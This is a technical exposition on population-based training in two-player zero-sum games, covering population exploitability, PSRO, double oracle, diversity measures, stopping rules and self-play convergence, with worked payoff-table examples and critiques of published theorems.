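Conversely, suppose the population exploitability is zero. Some pair in the hulls attains the minimum, so it has zero exploitability and is an equilibrium by the result for pairs.

Because the two shortfalls are separate, we can check the condition for each player separately. The row player's hull must contain a strategy that guarantees the row player at least the value of the game, and the column player's hull must contain one that limits the row player to at most that value. These two strategies can come from different equilibria, since equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable.

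The condition depends on the hulls, not on the number of members. In rock-paper-scissors, a population of the three pure throws meets it, and so does a single member that plays each throw a third of the time. A population of pure throws needs all three, because the only equilibrium uses all of them.

### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

Yao and colleagues state the condition for "an arbitrary NE of the full game". Taken literally, this means that each equilibrium is in the hulls exactly when population exploitability is zero, so a score of zero would require the hulls to contain every equilibrium. A small game shows that this reading is false. The row player chooses $a$ or $b$, the column player chooses $c$ or $d$, and the table gives the row player's payoffs:

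| | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0 | −1 |

The value of the game is 0. The row player guarantees it by playing $a$, and the column player concedes at most 0 whatever they play. Both $(a, c)$ and $(a, d)$ are therefore equilibria. Let the row player's population be $\{a\}$ and the column player's be $\{c\}$. The only available pair is $(a, c)$, so population exploitability is zero. But the equilibrium $(a, d)$ is missing, because $d$ is not in the column player's hull.

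The published proof supports the weaker reading. It shows that population exploitability is zero if the hulls contain any equilibrium. Conversely, when population exploitability is zero, it gives a pair in the hulls with zero exploitability, which may be any of the game's equilibria. The theorem should therefore say that the hulls contain *some* equilibrium. Wang and colleagues had already written that the measure reaches zero exactly when the populations contain "an NE". The two readings agree in games with only one equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors.

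### When the restricted equilibrium is the wrong one

Proposition 3.3 of the same paper, which matters more in practice, has a similar problem. According to its last sentence, "a meta NE" (a restricted equilibrium) is an equilibrium of the full game once population exploitability is zero. This is true of at least one restricted equilibrium. When population exploitability is zero, some pair in the hulls is an equilibrium of the full game. Neither player can gain by switching to any strategy, including a member of their own population, so the pair is also a restricted equilibrium.

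Even when population exploitability is zero, a restricted equilibrium can be exploitable. In the game above, suppose the row player has $a$ and $b$ and the column player has only $c$. The hulls contain $(a, c)$, so population exploitability is zero. But $a$ and $b$ both earn 0 against $c$, so $(b, c)$ is also a restricted equilibrium. Its exploitability is 1, because the column player could switch to $d$ and win 1. The restricted game's payoff matrix contains only two zeros, so it gives a solver no basis for choosing $a$ over $b$.

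This problem doesn't require an exact tie, which would be rare among learned strategies, and breaking the tie can make it worse. Suppose that $b$ earns 0.001 against $c$ instead of 0. The only restricted equilibrium is now $(b, c)$, and its exploitability is 1.001, because the column player could go from losing 0.001 to winning 1. The pair $(a, c)$ has an exploitability of only 0.001, which is the population exploitability. So a population exploitability close to zero doesn't limit how exploitable the restricted equilibrium is, even when there is only one.

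The proof of Proposition 3.3 covers only the restricted equilibrium that PSRO computed in its final round, when the best responses to it already lie in the hulls, and shows that this pair is an equilibrium of the full game. The pair $(b, c)$ doesn't meet this condition, since the best response to $b$ is $d$, which the column player doesn't have. PSRO would therefore add $d$ and continue, and $(b, c)$ would no longer be a restricted equilibrium. The example shows that a trainer can't stop as soon as population exploitability reaches zero and play whichever restricted equilibrium the solver returns, though it doesn't show that PSRO fails. The trainer must either play the best mixture or check the exploitability of the restricted equilibrium itself.

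### Larger hulls

A larger hull never raises population exploitability, but it doesn't always lower it. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10, and whoever names the higher number wins 1. Both populations start with the number 1, and training always adds the smallest number that beats the restricted equilibrium, which is to play the highest number so far. Every addition is a best response and enlarges the hulls. But until the populations contain 10, an opponent can always win by naming it. Population exploitability therefore stays at 2 through eight additions, then drops to 0 when both populations gain 10.

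Yao and colleagues prove only that enlarging the hull doesn't raise population exploitability, but they sometimes claim more. They write in Theorem 4.4 that enlarging it will "hence reduce" population exploitability, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) makes the same inference. The reduction is an expectation about typical games, which experiments can test.

### Why a larger gamescape can mislead

Several versions of PSRO encourage variety by a different measure, the gamescape. Each member of a population has a list of payoffs against every member of the opponent's population, and the gamescape is the set of all mixtures of these lists. David Balduzzi and colleagues introduced the term in 2019, and later methods have rewarded new strategies for enlarging the gamescape.

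Theorem 3.4 of Yao and colleagues says that enlarging the gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering population exploitability. Their example extends rock-paper-scissors by giving the row player a strong version of each throw. It beats the ordinary throw of the same type and otherwise does at least as well as the ordinary version:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
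| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Strong rock** | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Strong paper** | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Strong scissors** | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The value of this game is 1/3, which the row player guarantees by playing the three strong throws equally often. Suppose the row player's population is scissors, strong rock and strong paper, and the column player's is rock and paper. (The original example also gives the column player an equal mix of rock and paper, which does not change the hull.) The row player's payoffs against rock and paper are (−1, 1) for scissors, (1, −1) for strong rock and (1, 1) for strong paper. The gamescape is the triangle with these corners, and the two payoffs at any point in it sum to at least zero.

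The row player can now add one of two strategies. Strong scissors earns (−1, 1) against rock and paper, as scissors does, so it leaves the gamescape unchanged. An equal mix of rock and strong rock earns (1/2, −1). These payoffs add up to −1/2, so the point lies outside the triangle and the gamescape grows. A trainer who wants a larger gamescape would choose the mix.

Population exploitability favours strong scissors. The column player's contribution to it is the same in every case. Strong paper beats both rock and paper, so the column player concedes 1 with any mixture, which is 2/3 more than the value. The row player's original population can guarantee at most 1/5, which is 2/15 less than the value, by playing scissors and strong rock with probability 2/5 each and strong paper with probability 1/5.

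| Row player adds | Gamescape | Highest guarantee | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Strong scissors | Unchanged | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Equal mix of rock and strong rock | Larger | 1/5 | 4/5 |

Adding strong scissors gives the row player all three strong throws, and so the full value. Adding the mix of rock and strong rock does not help, because a column player who throws rock 1/5 of the time and paper and scissors 2/5 each limits every member, including the new one, to 1/5 or less.

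The gamescape doesn't reflect the benefit of strong scissors because it includes payoffs only against the opponent's current population. Strong scissors gets a different payoff from scissors only when the opponent throws scissors, which the column player's population doesn't include. Unusual results also enlarge the gamescape, whether they are good or bad. The mix of rock and strong rock enlarged it by losing to paper, as strong rock already did, while winning less against rock. Yao and colleagues warn that training for a larger gamescape can encourage a player to lose on purpose.

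Their second example is a symmetric game, where both players have the same options. Adding a strategy that beats both current members by 1 enlarges the gamescape, while adding another strategy leaves it unchanged. By their halved measure, the row player's part of population exploitability is about 2 after adding the winning strategy and about 0.17 after adding the other. So a strategy that beats everything in the current population isn't guaranteed to be useful either.

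### Evidence from training

Liu and colleagues compared several versions of PSRO on a game in which each strategy is a point on a plane with nine humps, and no single hump is best. One version rewarded new strategies for behaving differently from earlier ones. Its restricted equilibrium had an exploitability of 0.41, compared with 0.13 for the same method without the reward. The populations' effectivities were almost identical, at −0.126 and −0.125 against the strongest opponents in the test. So the reward seems to have made the restricted equilibrium much more exploitable without making the population less effective. The effectivities are estimates, because the researchers had to train the opponents.

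Yao and colleagues then designed a method that aims directly at a larger hull. When it trains a new strategy, it adds a bonus for the strategy's distance from the current hull. A weight controls the size of the bonus, and a weight of zero gives ordinary PSRO. They report halved exploitabilities for the final populations:

| Game | No bonus | Best weight tested | Largest weight tested |
|---|---|---|---|
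| Seven-hump game | 0.409 | 0.017 | 0.082 |
| Leduc poker | 0.590 | 0.356 | 0.664 |

A moderate diversity bonus lowered exploitability in both games, by a factor of more than 20 in the seven-hump game. In Leduc poker, however, the largest bonus left the population more exploitable than no bonus. This fits the theory, which guarantees only that a larger hull does not increase exploitability. Training that puts too much weight on diversity puts less on finding strategies that reduce exploitability.

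They also tested the method on a payoff table for 888 strategies in the video game StarCraft II, where it reduced both the restricted equilibrium's exploitability and population exploitability more than the other methods did. They couldn't calculate exploitability in an eight-card version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes, so they measured win rates against three other versions of PSRO, which is weaker evidence. Their method won 58% to 64% of its games against them.

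A later comparison by Zhang, Yang and colleagues was less favourable. Their method, Global PSRO, trains several candidate strategies and keeps the one that leaves population exploitability lowest. In 13-card Goofspiel, its estimated population exploitability was 0.046 after 154 million steps of play, compared with 0.193 for ordinary PSRO. Yao and colleagues' method reached 0.211 when it trained against the restricted equilibrium, as ordinary PSRO does, and 0.149 with its best choice of training opponent. Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that adding diverse strategies doesn't reliably improve a population, although a diversity bonus did help their own method in Leduc poker.

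The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. In the same comparison, the estimated population exploitability of one version of PSRO rose from 0.200 to 0.254 between two checkpoints. True population exploitability can't rise when a population only gains members, so at least some of that increase must be estimation error. Global PSRO's lead over the best rival version of Yao and colleagues' method is about 0.10, roughly twice that increase. The comparison also uses the quantity Global PSRO is designed to minimise, though the researchers report the restricted equilibrium's exploitability as well.

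The best mixture isn't always the best opponent to train against, even though it is the better measure of a population. *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) found that training against it didn't necessarily improve overall performance. The best mixture may hardly change when the population gains a strategy, so training keeps producing similar responses. The restricted equilibrium is often easier to exploit, but it may change more from round to round, which would lead training to new strategies.

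## Stopping when no best response improves

Double oracle and PSRO expand each player's restricted strategy set by adding best responses to the restricted equilibrium, and can stop once those responses no longer improve either player's payoff. If the responses are exact, the restricted equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium of the full game. Reaching that point can take an enormous number of rounds, and training with approximate responses may stop too early.

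### Double oracle and PSRO step by step

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) introduced double oracle in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. Their example is a robot that has to cross a building while an adversary's hidden sensors watch for it. The robot's pure strategies are paths, and the adversary's are sensor placements. There are too many paths to list in a matrix, but against a fixed mixture of placements a standard shortest-path algorithm quickly finds the best one. A routine that returns a best response to a fixed mixture is an oracle, and the method uses one for each player:

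1. Start each player's population with any one pure strategy.
2. Solve the restricted game, which gives a mixture $x$ for the row player and $y$ for the column player.
3. Find a pure best response to $y$ among all the row player's strategies, and a pure best response to $x$ among all the column player's.
4. If both responses are already in the populations, stop and return $(x, y)$. Otherwise add them and go back to step 2.

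Step 3 also gives the two best-response payoffs whose difference is the exploitability of $(x, y)$, so double oracle can measure it in every round with one subtraction. In practice, McMahan and colleagues stop once the exploitability falls below a chosen tolerance.

On a map of 54 by 45 cells with 32 possible sensor placements, double oracle took 15 rounds and 1.9 seconds, while solving the full game by linear programming took 56.8 seconds. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 placements, double oracle took 30 rounds and 18 seconds, while linear programming took about 8,700 seconds, although the computer was short of memory when running the larger linear program.

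PSRO keeps this loop but replaces the parts that don't scale. Lanctot and colleagues (2017) start each player with a strategy that moves at random. In each round, a reinforcement learner plays many games against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture. That mixture stays fixed during training, so the learner faces an ordinary single-player problem. PSRO also uses simulation to fill in the restricted game's payoffs. When each player has $k$ strategies and adds one more, there are $2k+1$ new pairings to simulate.

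The training mixture can differ from the restricted equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues also tried rules that give every member of the population at least a small probability, because a response trained only against the restricted equilibrium may play badly in situations that the equilibrium never reaches.

### Why the stopping rule works

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the row and column players' populations, and let $(x, y)$ be the restricted equilibrium. Suppose that the row player's oracle returns a strategy $r$ that is already in $P$. Because $r$ is a best response in the full game, no row strategy earns more than $r$ against $y$. Because $(x, y)$ is an equilibrium of the restricted game, no member of $P$ earns more than $x$ against $y$, and $r$ is a member of $P$. So

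$$x^\top A y \;\ge\; r^\top A y \;=\; \max_i \,(Ay)_i,$$

which means that $x$ is itself a best response to $y$ in the full game. If the column player's oracle also returns a member of $Q$, the same argument shows that $y$ is a best response to $x$. The pair is then an equilibrium of the full game.

If only one of the two best responses is already in its player's strategy set, that player has nothing to gain by switching, but the other player may, so the method has to continue.

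Double oracle always reaches this point in a finite game. If the game has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the populations can gain at most $m + n - 2$ strategies after the first pair, and every round before the algorithm stops adds at least one. In the worst case, the populations end up containing every strategy, and the restricted game is the full game.

### New responses and profitable responses

The proof shows that if the oracles find nothing new, the restricted equilibrium solves the full game. The converse is false, because at an equilibrium a new response can tie with the current strategy. The following symmetric game, which reproduces every figure in the three-strategy example of McAleer and colleagues, illustrates this. The entries are the row player's payoffs:

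| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Strategy 2** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **Strategy 3** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The value of the game is 0. A row player who uses the three strategies with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ earns $p_2$ against strategy 1, $2p_3 - p_1$ against strategy 2 and $-2p_2$ against strategy 3. An equilibrium strategy has to guarantee at least 0, so it never uses strategy 2 and uses strategy 3 at least a third of the time. Playing only strategy 3 meets both conditions.

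Suppose both populations start with strategy 3 alone. The restricted equilibrium is 3 against 3, which is already an equilibrium of the full game. But strategies 1 and 3 both earn 0 against strategy 3, so the oracles may return strategy 1. Since that response is new, double oracle adds it and continues. Every payoff in the restricted game of strategies 1 and 3 is 0, so the solver may return strategy 1 against strategy 1, which has an exploitability of 2. The oracles then return strategy 2, and the method doesn't reach an equilibrium again until the third round, when both populations contain all three strategies.

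A better rule is to stop when neither player has a profitable response, meaning one that earns more than the player's current mixture. The gains from the two players' best responses make up exploitability, so this happens exactly when the pair is an equilibrium. A profitable response to a restricted equilibrium is always new, because no strategy already in the population earns more than the equilibrium mixture. Adding only profitable responses therefore still guarantees that the method ends, and the method would have stopped in the first round here.

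### Exploitability can rise along the way

Starting both players with strategy 1 instead gives the run described in the previous section, in which double oracle's exploitability rises from 2 to 4. The table also shows the third round, where double oracle reaches an equilibrium:

| Populations | Restricted equilibrium | Its exploitability | Least exploitable mixture | Its exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
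| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 with probability 2/3, 2 with probability 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3, or a mix of 1 and 3 | 0 | The same | 0 |

Double oracle adds strategy 2 because it beats strategy 1, although no equilibrium uses strategy 2. A best response only has to do well against the current mixture. Here the next mixture consists entirely of strategy 2, which loses 2 to strategy 3. In a nine-strategy version of the game, exploitability rose in every round except the last.

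Trainers who may have to stop early can limit exploitability by keeping, for each player, the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff so far. In the first round, each player's strategy guarantees −1, and in the second only −2. Returning the first round's strategies after two rounds therefore gives an exploitability of 2 instead of 4. The two players' best strategies can come from different rounds.

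McAleer and colleagues designed anytime double oracle to prevent the rise in exploitability. It instead adds best responses to each player's least exploitable mixture, which it finds by solving a game where that player may use only their population and the opponent may use any strategy. In this example, it still takes three rounds to reach equilibrium, as double oracle does, so it helps only if the run stops early.

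Anytime double oracle needs a stricter stopping rule because its mixtures are not an equilibrium of the restricted game, so a profitable response can already be in the population. Against the mixture in the second round, strategies 2 and 3 both earn 2/3. If the oracle returned strategy 2, which is already in the population, the next round would be identical and exploitability would stay at 4/3. The oracle must therefore return a best response outside the population whenever one exists, and the method can stop only when the populations contain all the best responses.

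The proof that this stricter rule works compares four payoffs. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' mixtures when the method stops. Let $y'$ be the unrestricted column player's equilibrium strategy in the game that produced $x$, and let $x'$ be the unrestricted row player's in the game that produced $y$. Since $y'$ mixes best responses to $x$, and $Q$ contains all of them, the column player can make $y'$ from $Q$. Likewise, the row player can make $x'$ from $P$. Then

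$$x^\top A y \;\le\; x'^\top A y \;\le\; x'^\top A y' \;\le\; x^\top A y' \;\le\; x^\top A y.$$

The inequalities hold, from left to right, because $x'$ is a best response to $y$, $y$ is the column player's best choice from $Q$ against $x'$, $x$ is the row player's best choice from $P$ against $y'$, and $y'$ is a best response to $x$. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all the payoffs are equal. The pair is therefore an equilibrium, since $x$ does as well against $y$ as the best response $x'$ does, and $y$ does as well against $x$ as the best response $y'$ does.

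### How long it can take

Double oracle is guaranteed to end, but the guarantee gives little idea of how many rounds it will take. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) note that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play, even in games too large to write out in full. They also construct games with short descriptions in which double oracle needs exponentially many rounds.

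In the simplest example, one player writes a string of $k$ binary digits and the other tries to guess it. There are $2^k$ strings, and the only equilibrium uses all of them equally often, so any method that adds one pure strategy per player at a time needs at least $2^k$ strategies per player to reach it. Approximate solutions come quickly, however. After about 100 rounds, both players have the same 50 strings, and the guesser is right 1 time in 50. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a writer who switches to a string outside the population gains only 0.04.

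In another of their games, each player names a whole number from 0 to $2^k - 1$, and the higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to name the highest number. But the best response to a mixture whose highest number is $m$ is never more than $m + 1$, because a higher number would win only 1 against $m$ instead of 2. The highest number in the populations therefore rises by at most one per round, so reaching the equilibrium from random starting numbers takes at least about $2^k/3$ rounds on average. For $k = 20$, that is roughly 350,000 rounds, and the restricted equilibrium remains badly exploitable throughout.

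The players write these numbers one digit at a time without seeing each other's digits, so the number of states grows only in proportion to $k$. The result doesn't depend on how ties are broken, because every restricted equilibrium and every best response is unique. The population needs only one more strategy, but the best-response rule finds it very slowly.

Ties do matter in a third game, in which a referee announces one of $k$ situations at random. In one of them, the players play matching pennies. In each of the others, the column player wins only if the row player chooses 0 and the column player chooses 1, so the row player can always win by choosing 1. Against a row player who does this, the column player's choices in those $k - 1$ situations don't affect the result, so $2^{k-1}$ plans tie. If the start and the tie-breaking are both unlucky, double oracle takes at least $2^{k-1}$ rounds,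 although each player has an equilibrium strategy that mixes only two plans.

Zhang and Sandholm point out that this last bound fails if the method adds only profitable responses, because the responses the column player adds earn nothing extra. Their other bounds still hold. They leave open whether a rule of this kind always makes double oracle fast in games where the players can see the full state and each position has a single history.

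### Choosing additions by their effect on the population

The number-naming game suggests that the problem comes from the choice of training opponent. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, whose Global PSRO was compared in the previous section, prove that this problem is general. Their Theorem 3.2 applies to any rule that picks the training mixture using only the payoffs among the current members, as double oracle and fictitious play do. For any such rule and any size $N$, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ strategies in which the rule either never finds an equilibrium or finds one only after adding every strategy.

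The proof builds the game while the method runs. The rule's mixture depends only on payoffs among existing members, so the payoffs of later strategies can still be chosen. Each step of the construction adds a strategy that beats all the earlier ones and is a best response to the current mixture but not to any earlier mixture. The last strategy beats all the others, so it is an equilibrium on its own, but the rule can't find it until it has added all the others.

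Their Theorem 3.3 shows that such a game need not be inherently hard to solve. For any odd number $S$, the game can be built so that its equilibrium uses $S$ strategies and a different rule reaches it within $S + 2$ rounds. But that rule needs the payoffs of the full game, so nobody could use it in practice.

Global PSRO tries to obtain some of that missing information by estimating how each candidate strategy would change population exploitability. In each round, it draws several mixtures of the population, one by a standard rule such as the restricted equilibrium and the rest at random, and trains a response to each. It then adds the response that gives the lowest estimated population exploitability, along with the opponent strategy it trained to make that estimate.

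Training each response separately would take a lot of computation, so a single neural network learns all of them, with the mixture as an extra input. The method also raises the estimate when the new strategy has little weight in the best mixture, because an apparent improvement is then more likely to be an error.

With exact responses, the method keeps the guarantee of the ordinary rule if it chooses that rule's response whenever several candidates tie. Theorem 4.3 adds a bound on the expected number of additions $T$ in a family of games that defeat any given rule of the ordinary kind:

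$$\mathbb{E}[T] \;\le\; 2 + \frac{2S}{1 - (1-c)^{K-1}},$$

where $K$ is the number of mixtures per round and $c$ is a lower bound on the chance that a random mixture leads to a particular missing equilibrium strategy. With $S = 1$ and very many mixtures, the bound approaches four additions. But $c$ depends on the game, and may be tiny. With 11 mixtures per round, the bound is about 23 if $c$ is 0.01 and about 203 if $c$ is 0.001.

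The table below shows how estimates of population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel changed during training, on the same halved scale as the final scores for Global PSRO and ordinary PSRO in the previous section. NeuPL, which also stores its whole population in one network, got its best result with α-Rank, an alternative to the restricted equilibrium.

| Method | 19 million steps | 38 million | 77 million | 154 million |
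|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.160 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| PSRO | 0.579 | 0.411 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL with α-Rank | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.169 | 0.132 |

Global PSRO was behind NeuPL at first, but by 38 million steps it had reached a level that ordinary PSRO hadn't reached after 154 million. In Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO did as well as Global PSRO or slightly better, probably because a handful of strategies can represent the whole game.

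The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. Picking a response at random from the same candidates did much worse than picking the one with the lowest estimate, so the selection step seems to account for much of the gain. Replacing the estimates with exact values helped only a little. These tests used small games where exact values are available, with four runs per comparison.

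### Adding randomised strategies

Choosing pure strategies more carefully can't help when every equilibrium mixes a great many of them, as in the string-guessing game. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead adds strategies that play randomly. A strategy that chooses each digit by tossing a coin guarantees the value there on its own, so a population that contains it needs none of the pure strings.

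Finding the ideal randomised strategy is as hard as solving the game, so Self-Play PSRO settles for a rough approximation. In each round, three processes run together for each player:

- The opponent's strategy learns to beat the player's current mixture.
- A new strategy for the player learns to beat that opponent.
- The weights of the player's mixture, which includes the new strategy, shift towards whatever does well against that opponent.

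The new strategy keeps changing as its opponent changes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it might move from paper to scissors to rock. At the end of the round, the method adds the average of all the strategy's versions, which in this example is a mix of all three moves. It also adds a best response, as Anytime PSRO does. The new strategy learns from games that the other training generates, so the method needs more computation but no extra games.

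McAleer and colleagues report that their method had lower exploitability than PSRO and Anytime PSRO in Leduc poker and a very small version of Battleship. In Leduc poker, the improvement was large from the first round.

They motivate the method with a cycle of six strategies, each of which beats one neighbour and loses to the other. They claim that any method adding only pure best responses needs all six, which is not quite right, because playing every second strategy, each a third of the time, is also an equilibrium. The claim holds for a cycle with an odd number of strategies, where the only equilibrium uses all of them equally often.

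### When the best response is only approximate

A reinforcement learner returns the best response it has found, which may fall short of the true one. Suppose the learned responses gain $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ over the current strategies, and the true best responses would gain $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ more. The exploitability is then

$$E(x, y) = \hat g_1 + \hat g_2 + \delta_1 + \delta_2.$$

If the learners find no gain, the trainer knows only that the exploitability is at most $\delta_1 + \delta_2$, and usually doesn't know either number. For example, if both populations contain only rock and paper and the learners never try scissors, the trainer would measure an exploitability of 0 when the true value is 2.

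The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the result of such a search a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, meaning that a search with the available resources failed to refute that the pair is an equilibrium. According to the survey, PSRO still converges in finite games when it trains against the restricted equilibrium, provided the learner has some chance of finding a profitable response whenever one exists. Given enough rounds, the learner will find one, but a trainer who stops after the first failed search has no such assurance.

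Checking whether a response is new doesn't work as a stopping rule for neural networks, because two networks trained separately are almost never identical. Nearly every response counts as new, even if it plays almost exactly like an existing member of the population. Trainers instead stop after a fixed number of rounds, or when the estimated gains from new responses fall below a threshold.

Errors in the payoff table matter too, because PSRO solves the restricted game using payoffs estimated from simulated games. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true payoff, a player may still be able to gain up to $2\eta$ by switching from the solver's equilibrium to another member of the population. Exploitability can therefore be as high as $4\eta$ even if the exact best responses are already in the population. McAleer and colleagues played 3,000 games for each pair of strategies in their Anytime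 PSRO experiments on Leduc poker and Goofspiel. If a win scored 1 and a loss −1, the average of 3,000 results would typically be off by about 0.02, so this error alone could produce an exploitability of up to 0.08.

The experiments show only the combined effect of these errors. In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues found that PSRO improved faster at first than neural fictitious self-play, which learns an average of its past strategies, but then levelled off at a higher exploitability than fictitious self-play eventually reached. They suggest a different cause, that PSRO mixes less accurately deep in the game because it randomises only once, when it draws a complete strategy.

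McAleer and colleagues also tested learned responses in Leduc poker. Exploitability rose and fell during training with ordinary PSRO, but tended not to rise with Anytime PSRO. Anytime PSRO still finished with much higher exploitability than counterfactual regret minimisation, which works through the whole game tree, would achieve.

### Responding to only part of the equilibrium

The stopping proof also requires each oracle to respond to the opponent's whole mixture. PSRO-rN, which David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2019, deliberately breaks this requirement. To encourage variety, it trains each strategy that has positive probability in the restricted equilibrium against only the equilibrium strategies it beats or ties, which builds on its strengths and ignores its weaknesses.

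This can end the search too early even with exact responses. Add a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors that earns 1/4 against each of the three throws and 0 against itself. It beats everything else, so the only equilibrium is for both players to use it. Suppose PSRO-rN starts with rock:

- Against rock, paper earns 1 and the fourth strategy only 1/4, so the method adds paper.
- The restricted equilibrium is now paper. Scissors earns 1 against it, so the method adds scissors.
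- The restricted equilibrium is now an equal mix of all three throws. Rock trains only against rock and scissors, which it ties with and beats. In that company, rock earns 1/2 on average and the fourth strategy 1/4, so rock's best response is rock. Paper and scissors likewise find nothing better than themselves.

PSRO-rN adds no more strategies and stops. But against the full mix, the fourth strategy earns 1/4 while every throw earns 0, so each player could gain 1/4 and the exploitability is 1/2. In the same round, double oracle would compare strategies against the full mix and add the fourth strategy, which solves the game.

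*Pipeline PSRO* (2020) gives a different counterexample, proving that PSRO-rN need not converge to an equilibrium. In its experiments, PSRO-rN also failed to converge reliably on games with random payoffs. The paper's method speeds up PSRO by training several responses at once, arranged in levels. Each trains against the restricted equilibrium of all the strategies below it, including those it loses to. The method keeps PSRO's guarantee of reaching an approximate equilibrium.

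## Whether self-play settles at an equilibrium

Double oracle and PSRO stop only after searching for better responses to the strategies they return. Most self-play methods don't run this search and keep adjusting one strategy against itself or its past versions. For several common methods, the average of the strategies played approaches equilibrium while the latest strategy cycles around it. Methods that pull the learner towards a reference strategy can make the latest strategy converge, but some converge to a point near the equilibrium, not the equilibrium itself.

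### A best response to itself

In a symmetric game, both players choose from the same strategies, and swapping seats swaps the payoffs. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, and chess becomes symmetric if a coin toss decides who plays White. When the game is also zero-sum, its payoff matrix $A$ satisfies $A^\top = -A$. A self-play program uses one strategy $x$ in both seats, so its expected payoff against itself is $x^\top A x$. Swapping the seats reverses the sign of this payoff but changes nothing else, since both seats use $x$, so the payoff must be 0.

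The exploitability formula also becomes simpler. The row player's payoff from $x$ against column $j$ is $-(Ax)_j$, so the smallest of these payoffs is minus the largest entry of $Ax$, and

$$E(x,x) = 2\max_i \,(Ax)_i.$$

The result for pairs implies that $x$ paired with its own copy has zero exploitability exactly when $x$ is a best response to itself, that is, when no pure strategy earns more than 0 against $x$.

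A program has therefore solved the game if no strategy in the game, including those the learner never tried, does better against it than the program itself does. This result identifies the equilibrium as a point where the learner could settle, but doesn't show that the learner will reach it or stay there.

### Why a learner leaves, or never arrives

Every strategy is a best response to uniform play in rock-paper-scissors, so a learner that starts at the equilibrium and looks for a pure best response may return rock. It then cycles through paper, scissors and rock, and the exploitability of each version against its own copy stays at 2. More generally, a learner that returns only pure strategies can't stay at an equilibrium in a game whose equilibria all require mixing.

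Self-play may not settle even when a game has a pure equilibrium. The previous section added a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors that earns 1/4 against each throw and 0 against itself. This strategy is the only best response to itself, so it is an equilibrium, and a learner that starts there stays. But a learner that starts with rock cycles through the three throws and never plays the fourth strategy, because the throw that beats its current one always earns more than the fourth strategy would.

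Learners that change gradually can cycle too. In a standard model, the replicator equation, each probability grows at a percentage rate equal to the amount by which that strategy outperforms the current mixture. Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors when a learner plays its own copy. The mixture earns 0, so

$$\frac{d \ln r}{dt} = s - p, \qquad \frac{d \ln p}{dt} = r - s, \qquad \frac{d \ln s}{dt} = p - r.$$

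The three rates add up to zero, so the product $rps$ never changes. It equals 1/27 at the equilibrium and less everywhere else. A learner that starts with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 keeps a product of 1/32, so it orbits the equilibrium without converging to it.

Real training takes steps of finite size, which tend to push the orbit outwards. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) ran self-play by gradient ascent, in which each player repeatedly shifts its strategy in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. After 5,000 steps, the latest pair of strategies had an exploitability of 1.999 in rock-paper-scissors and 1.998 in matching pennies. The worst possible score in either game is 2.

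### Fictitious play and the average of past play

Suppose two players use fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors, each best-responding to all of the other's past throws. Both start with rock and keep their current throw when it ties with another as the best response. They throw rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on. From the third run on, each run is three throws longer than the one before, because it takes more throws to change the best response to a longer record.

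| Rounds played | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average | Exploitability of the latest throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1, 3, 6 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 19 | 10, 3, 6 | 0.42 | 2 |
| 31 | 10, 15, 6 | 0.32 | 2 |
| 14,851 | (after 100 runs) | 0.013 | 2 |

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that, under fictitious play, the exploitability of the players' average strategies tends to zero in every finite two-player zero-sum game, however the players break ties. Their throws needn't settle, and here both players keep making the same throw in ever longer runs.

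After $n$ runs, the players in this example have played about $1.5n^2$ rounds and the exploitability is about $4/(3n)$. Exploitability therefore falls in proportion to $t^{-1/2}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Savcı's fictitious play ended with an exploitability of 0.0247 after 5,000 rounds, close to the 0.023 calculated here.

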